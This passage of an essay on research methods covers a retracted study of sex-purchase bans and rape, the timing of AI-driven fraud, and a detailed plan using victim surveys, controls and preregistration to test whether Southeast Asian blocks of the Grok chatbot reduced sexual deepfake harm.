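According to Retraction Watch's *Sex pay ban paper earns a retraction*, the journal published Ciacci's re-analysis as a separate paper in March 2025, then retracted the original in June because its results were "not supported by the data". In *No Evidence that Banning the Purchase of Sex Increases Rape* (2026), Adema, Folke and Rickne re-examined both papers. They report that the analyses often did not match their descriptions in the text, and that the evidence for an increase in rape disappears once they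 do.

Ciacci (2025) still rejects the retraction, arguing in *Re-Analysis of Adema et al. (2025a)* that coding mistakes did not produce the large estimate and that the later results differ because they estimate a different quantity. In a comment on the Retraction Watch article, Folke says that the second paper contains its own coding error, and that correcting it halves the estimates and makes them insignificant. Ciacci replies there that the alleged error was only a misprint in the text, and quotes the critics as conceding that a correctly implemented analysis can give large, significant estimates.

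Ciacci is right that a result can change with the method and still be true. The ban may have had some effect on rape, and a study of one country with no control group could easily miss it. But if some reasonable versions of an analysis show a large increase and others show none, the data do not support a claim of a 44% to 62% increase. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, concluded that the journal had followed due process.

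The argument took two years partly because the critics did not have the original data. Folke asked for them within days of publication and received only the code. He could not reproduce the result from figures available online. Publishing the data and code with the paper would have let any reader see which terms the software had deleted.

### Shocks that travel, and laws on AI

Generative AI capabilities can also reach countries at different times, much as fentanyl reached the states. Suppose that scammers can imitate voices convincingly in English from 2023 but in another language only from 2025, and that this adds 30 frauds per 100,000 people in each country. The English-speaking country passes a law at the start of 2025 that has no effect.

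| Frauds per 100,000 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking country, law in 2025 | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Other country, no law | 100 | 100 | 130 |

Comparing 2024 with 2026 suggests that the law prevented 30 frauds per 100,000. Starting from 2022 gives the correct answer, zero, and a chart of both series clearly shows the two-year delay, which a study that began in 2024 would have missed. Researchers can test for this problem by repeating the estimate with every possible first and last year, as the cannabis studies did by accident. If the estimate drifts steadily or changes sign, a shock that is still spreading is a likely explanation.

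Researchers can also align countries by the date the technology arrived, as Zoorob and colleagues did for fentanyl. They should base that date on something the law could not have changed, such as the release of the first model fluent in the country's language. The number of local users or police reports would be a poor choice because a ban can change both.

Readers need the data and code to check such a study. With those files for the study of ChatGPT's availability in 147 countries, for example, a reader could find out in a few minutes which quarters its main table covers.

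## How would one test whether blocking an AI image tool reduced harm?

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, over the sexual images people were making with it. Grok answers requests in public on X, Musk's social network, and xAI added photo editing in December 2025. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that users made millions of sexualized images of real people in the weeks that followed.

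| Country | Block began | Block ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | 22 days |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 days |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | 5 days |

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok (Ng and Tarigan, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, 2026). Indonesia cited the risk of AI-generated pornography. Malaysia's regulator acted because the misuse continued after it sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January (Media Selangor, *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok AI in Malaysia*, 2026). It lifted the block after X confirmed that it had put safeguards in place (Bernama, *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok*, 2026), and the other two governments gave similar reasons for restoring access.

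No published study appears to have measured the effects of these blocks. Fontana and colleagues sampled Grok's public replies, but only from 19 February, after all three blocks had ended.

The closest work is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which concerns an American law. On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for such fakes, shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared the fake-image sections of three other forums with synthetic controls, each built from the same forum's other pornographic sections. Posts and requests for fakes rose above the controls.

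But there was no reason for other pornography to grow as image generators improved. If fakes were going to multiply anyway, they would have risen above the synthetic control even with the law slowing their growth. On one forum the rise began before the House vote. The data also end in September 2025, months before platforms had to remove such images on request. The study is good evidence that a vote and one closure did not make activity collapse, but weak evidence about the effect of the law once in force.

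Indonesia may yet provide a better test if it blocks Grok again for a year and a researcher has time to prepare. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reports that the ministry restored access conditionally and said it could reimpose the ban.

### The effect to estimate

The measured effect of the block depends on whose harm is counted. Suppose that in a normal year people use AI to make sexual images of 1,000 Indonesians, 800 of them targeted by someone in Indonesia and 200 by someone abroad. People in Indonesia also make such images of 300 foreigners. If the block prevents a tenth of what people in Indonesia make, it spares 80 Indonesians and 30 foreigners. A survey in Indonesia could find the 80, which is 8% of Indonesian victims, but would miss the 30 foreigners.

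The researcher also has to identify the restrictions already in place when the block began. xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers on 8 January, two days before Indonesia acted, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). That limit also applied in control countries, so a comparison with them measures only what the block added. The comparison would also miss any effect of the blocks that came from pressure on the company. If xAI improved its safeguards worldwide because three governments had blocked Grok, the largest benefit of the blocks would also reach every control country.

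A precise version of the question is how much the block changed the share of Indonesians aged 15 to 24 who were depicted in a sexual AI image made that year, given the safeguards xAI had in place everywhere.

### Asking victims instead of counting police reports

Police reports are a poor outcome because a well-publicised block can itself change how many victims come forward. Repeated victim surveys avoid the police altogether. They ask random samples of people, in the same words before and after, whether anyone has made such an image of them in the past 12 months. The answers might look like this:

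| Share reporting an image | Before | After | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10% | 11% | +1 |
| Control countries | 10% | 13% | +3 |
| Difference | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The estimated effect is a fall of 2 percentage points from the 13% victim rate expected without a block, or about 15% fewer victims. To detect this effect with 80% power, each of the four surveys needs about 8,000 people, if sampling is the only source of error. If the harm is rarer among all adults, surveying them would be much more expensive. At a rate of 1%, detecting a 15% fall would take more than 130,000 people per survey.

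The real block lasted only 22 days, which is too short for this method. If 10% of young people become victims in a year, only 0.6% do in 22 days, and detecting a 15% fall in that share would take about 220,000 people per survey. Few victims could date an image that precisely, either.

Surveys also measure harm imperfectly, because victims who never find out about an image can't report it, and publicity about the block may make other victims more willing to tell an interviewer.

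The researcher could also count images directly, as Fontana and colleagues did. They had an AI model screen about 50,000 public conversations in which Grok had made an image. The model flagged 2,643, and a person checked each one and confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the conversations screened. The human check matters for a study of a block, because a constant number of false alarms would make any percentage fall in real cases look smaller.

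The 3% share of abusive requests would also be the wrong outcome to measure. If a block halved every kind of request to Grok, that share would stay the same while the number of victims fell by half. Counting abusive requests has a different weakness, because a few people make many of them. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so if a couple of them lost interest, the drop could be mistaken for an effect of a law.

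### Did people stop using the tool?

A block can only reduce harm by changing what people do, so the researcher needs evidence that use fell. Press reports offer a little evidence. A reporter for the news agency AFP sent Grok prompts from Kuala Lumpur on the first day of Malaysia's block and got no response. But people may have got around the block, as Italians did with ChatGPT. The restriction also applied only to Grok, not to the rest of X, according to Bernama (2026). Malaysians could therefore still see images that Grok made for users elsewhere.

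Better evidence would come from xAI's own logs, or from survey questions about Grok and its rivals. A researcher could sample Grok's public replies without the company's help, but the numbers would be small. Fontana and colleagues' sample contained about 41 confirmed cases a day worldwide. If 5% came from Indonesia, that would be about 45 in 22 days. A fall of 30% would remove about 14 of them, and chance alone produces a difference that large about one time in eight. The researcher would also have to guess which users were in Indonesia, perhaps from their language, though Indonesian is very close to Malay.

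The researcher can use survey questions about rival tools to estimate how large an effect to expect. Suppose Grok accounts for 40% of the images, the block stops three quarters of those requests, and half of the blocked users switch to another generator. Harm then falls by 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 15%. If the surveys showed a fall of 50%, the researcher should suspect another cause, since Grok made only 40% of the images.

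### Controls and dates

Neither Malaysia nor the Philippines could be an ordinary control country for Indonesia in a study of January 2026, because both also blocked Grok. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) gives the dates of the Philippine block, which fell entirely within Indonesia's. Malaysia could serve as a control for the nine days that Indonesia's block outlasted its own. Thailand or Viet Nam might serve as controls for the whole period if the researcher confirms that neither country restricted Grok or launched a campaign against it.

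A placebo test that ranks Indonesia against control countries needs at least 19 controls to reach the 5% threshold. Two surveys of 8,000 people in each of the 20 countries would take 320,000 interviews. A cheaper compromise is to survey only Indonesia and three or four controls, and to count public images in all 20 countries.

The dates matter as much. Governments acted in January because abuse had just surged, and a surge may subside without any law. xAI also imposed its own limit two days before the first block. Suppose people in Indonesia made 100 such images a day until 7 January, 40 on 9 January and 30 a day during the block. In monthly totals, the block would seem to have caused most of the fall. Daily figures would show a drop of 60 images a day before the block and 10 after it began, although a single day is an unreliable baseline.

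The researcher would run one survey just before the year-long block starts and another as it ends, so that the 12 months covered by the second survey match the block. Earlier surveys would show whether trends in harm already differed between Indonesia and the controls. A final survey a year after access returns would show whether harm rises again.

### Writing the plan down first

Before anyone sees the second survey's results, the researcher should deposit a dated plan in a public registry. The plan should name the main outcome, the control countries, the dates and the smallest effect worth detecting. It should also say how the researcher will interpret the results if the block fails. For example, if Grok use falls by less than a third, the researcher will report that the block was ineffective and will not attribute any change in harm to it.

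The plan limits researchers' freedom to pick a favourable result. Four possible sets of control countries, three choices of dates, and a choice between points and percentages give 24 estimates. Even if the block did nothing, the chance that at least one would be statistically significant is well above 5%.

A preregistered plan for studying AI cannot anticipate everything. For example, a rival company might release a more permissive image generator halfway through the year. Researchers can still analyse the effects of such a release, as long as they label the analysis as unplanned. Preregistration also makes it harder to hide a null result.

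### Checks on the estimate

Researchers can test whether something else changed by measuring an outcome that the block cannot affect. For example, both surveys could ask whether anyone made a sexual AI image of the respondent in 2024. Suppose the share who say yes rises from 5% to 6% in Indonesia and stays at 5% in the control countries. The block can't have changed what happened in 2024, so Indonesians have become about a fifth more likely to disclose such images. At the first survey's disclosure rate, the 11% in the second survey would be about 9.2%, and the estimated effect would grow from −2 to −3.8 percentage points.

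Phone theft is another possible check. If it also fell by 2 points relative to the controls, a new interviewing firm or a general fall in crime would be a more likely explanation than the block. Leaked genuine photographs would be a bad check, because people who can't make fakes may share real images instead.

A triple difference adds a comparison group within the country, such as young men. About 81% of the people in the images that Fontana and colleagues studied appeared to be women or girls, so a block should help young women more than young men.

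| Change in share reporting an image, points | Young women | Young men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | +1 (16% to 17%) | +1 (4% to 5%) | 0 |
| Control countries | +4 (16% to 20%) | +2 (4% to 6%) | +2 |
| Difference | −3 | −1 | −2 |

Subtracting the estimate for men (−1 point) from the estimate for women (−3) gives a triple difference of −2 points. This removes anything that shifted the answers of Indonesian men and women equally, such as a change in interviewers. But men are victims too, so the block may have spared 1% of young men. If it did, the effect on women is −3, and the triple difference understates it. If the men's −1 comes from the interviewing, the effect on women is −2. The method also needs a different assumption, that without the block the gap between women and men would have followed parallel trends in all the countries.

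Rambachan and Roth's method allows for trends that were not quite parallel. Suppose that earlier yearly surveys show the gap between Indonesia and the controls moving by 0.3 points in one year and 0.8 in another. The researcher then allows the unexplained shift in the year of the block to be as large as the largest earlier one, 0.8 points in either direction. In a simplified calculation with 8,000 people per survey, the 95% interval for the effect runs from −3.4 to −0.6 points if the trends were parallel. Allowing for the shift widens it to −4.2 to +0.2, which includes zero, so the block may have had no effect.

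The result therefore holds only if the shift was smaller than about 0.8 times the largest earlier one. With 30,000 people per survey, it would hold for a shift up to 1.6 times the largest earlier one. Even with unlimited interviews, this multiple could not exceed 2.5, because a shift of 2 points would explain the whole estimate. The researcher cannot determine from the surveys which multiple is realistic. A large anti-abuse campaign in Indonesian schools that year would be a reason to choose a high one.

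Finally, the report should show all 24 estimates, as Kendall did with 8,192 versions of the regression on rape and internet access. Suppose 18 of them lie between −1.2 and −2.6 points, and the other six, which all use Malaysia as a control, are close to zero. Readers can then see that the result depends on whether Malaysia is used as a control, and can ask whether the threat of a second block was enough to deter people there. Counting how many estimates are negative would not be a significance test, because all 24 use the same interviews. The plan should list the versions in advance and include only defensible ones, so that no one can hide an unwelcome result among dozens of bad estimates.

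### Following individuals

National figures can show that harm fell, but not whether it fell where people had been using Grok. A researcher could interview the same young people before and after the block and ask whether classmates used Grok to alter photographs. If the block worked, victims should become rarer mainly in schools where this use had been common. An equal fall in schools where nobody used Grok would point to another cause.

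A Danish study of chatbots at work shows how much individual records can add. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 answered each time. Statistics Denmark holds monthly data on every job, so the researchers could link each answer to that person's pay and hours before and after ChatGPT's launch.

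At the end of 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged it earned about 9% more than similar non-users without that encouragement, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more. Pay records show that these premiums existed before ChatGPT, so someone relying on a one-off survey might have wrongly credited chatbots with them. Difference-in-differences gives estimates close to zero for earnings and hours, and rules out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. This holds even for daily users and for people who say they save more than an hour a day.

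The 2% figure depends on an adjustment Humlum and Vestergaard made because users' pay was already growing slightly faster than other people's before ChatGPT. They subtracted that trend. Their month-by-month estimates, which leave it in, rule out only changes above 3%. They did find an effect on occupation, with users more likely to have moved to a new one. This suggests the method can detect changes, which makes the zeros for pay more convincing.

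The study can't show what AI did to the whole economy, because its comparison group lives in the same economy as the users. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that this missing intercept is small. The 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all Danish hours and earnings, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay. In the paper's model of the labour market, chatbot use affects other workers only if it changes the users' own pay or employment.

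These arguments make a large effect on pay unlikely but don't rule one out. The 20% share would also stay stable if AI moved pay equally in every occupation. Workers can't know what raise or job offer they would otherwise have had. The model also leaves out employers who stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, whether or not they use it now.

Young workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Employers' adoption of chatbots can explain at most 0.14 percentage points of that fall. The rest may have nothing to do with AI, or it may come from hiring freezes at firms whether or not they adopted chatbots.

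Pay is also a poor measure of output. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, so Danish firms could be producing more without paying more. A 2% effect on the pay of everyone in the 11 occupations would change national earnings by 0.4%, and the study has no direct estimate for the other 80% of earnings.

### What each result would support

In the table, changes in surveys and police reports are relative to the control countries, except in the last row.

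| Grok use in Indonesia | Victim surveys | Police reports | Most reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Up | The block reduced harm, and more victims went to the police |
| Down | Down | Down | The block reduced harm, though police figures can't confirm by how much |
| Down | Down, and so is phone theft | Down | Crime or the survey changed generally, so the block gets no clear credit |
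| Down | No change, within 0.5 points | Down | People switched tools, and fewer victims reported or police recorded fewer cases |
| Down | No change, within 3 points | Any | The study was too small to tell |
| Down | Up, and so are reports of images from 2024 | Up | Victims became readier to speak, and harm may have risen or fallen |
| Down | Up, with no change for 2024 | Up | Harm rose, perhaps because people moved to a more permissive tool |
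| No change | Down | Any | Something other than the block reduced harm |
| Down | Down equally in all countries | Any | xAI's worldwide safeguards may have worked, and the block added little beyond any pressure it put on the company |
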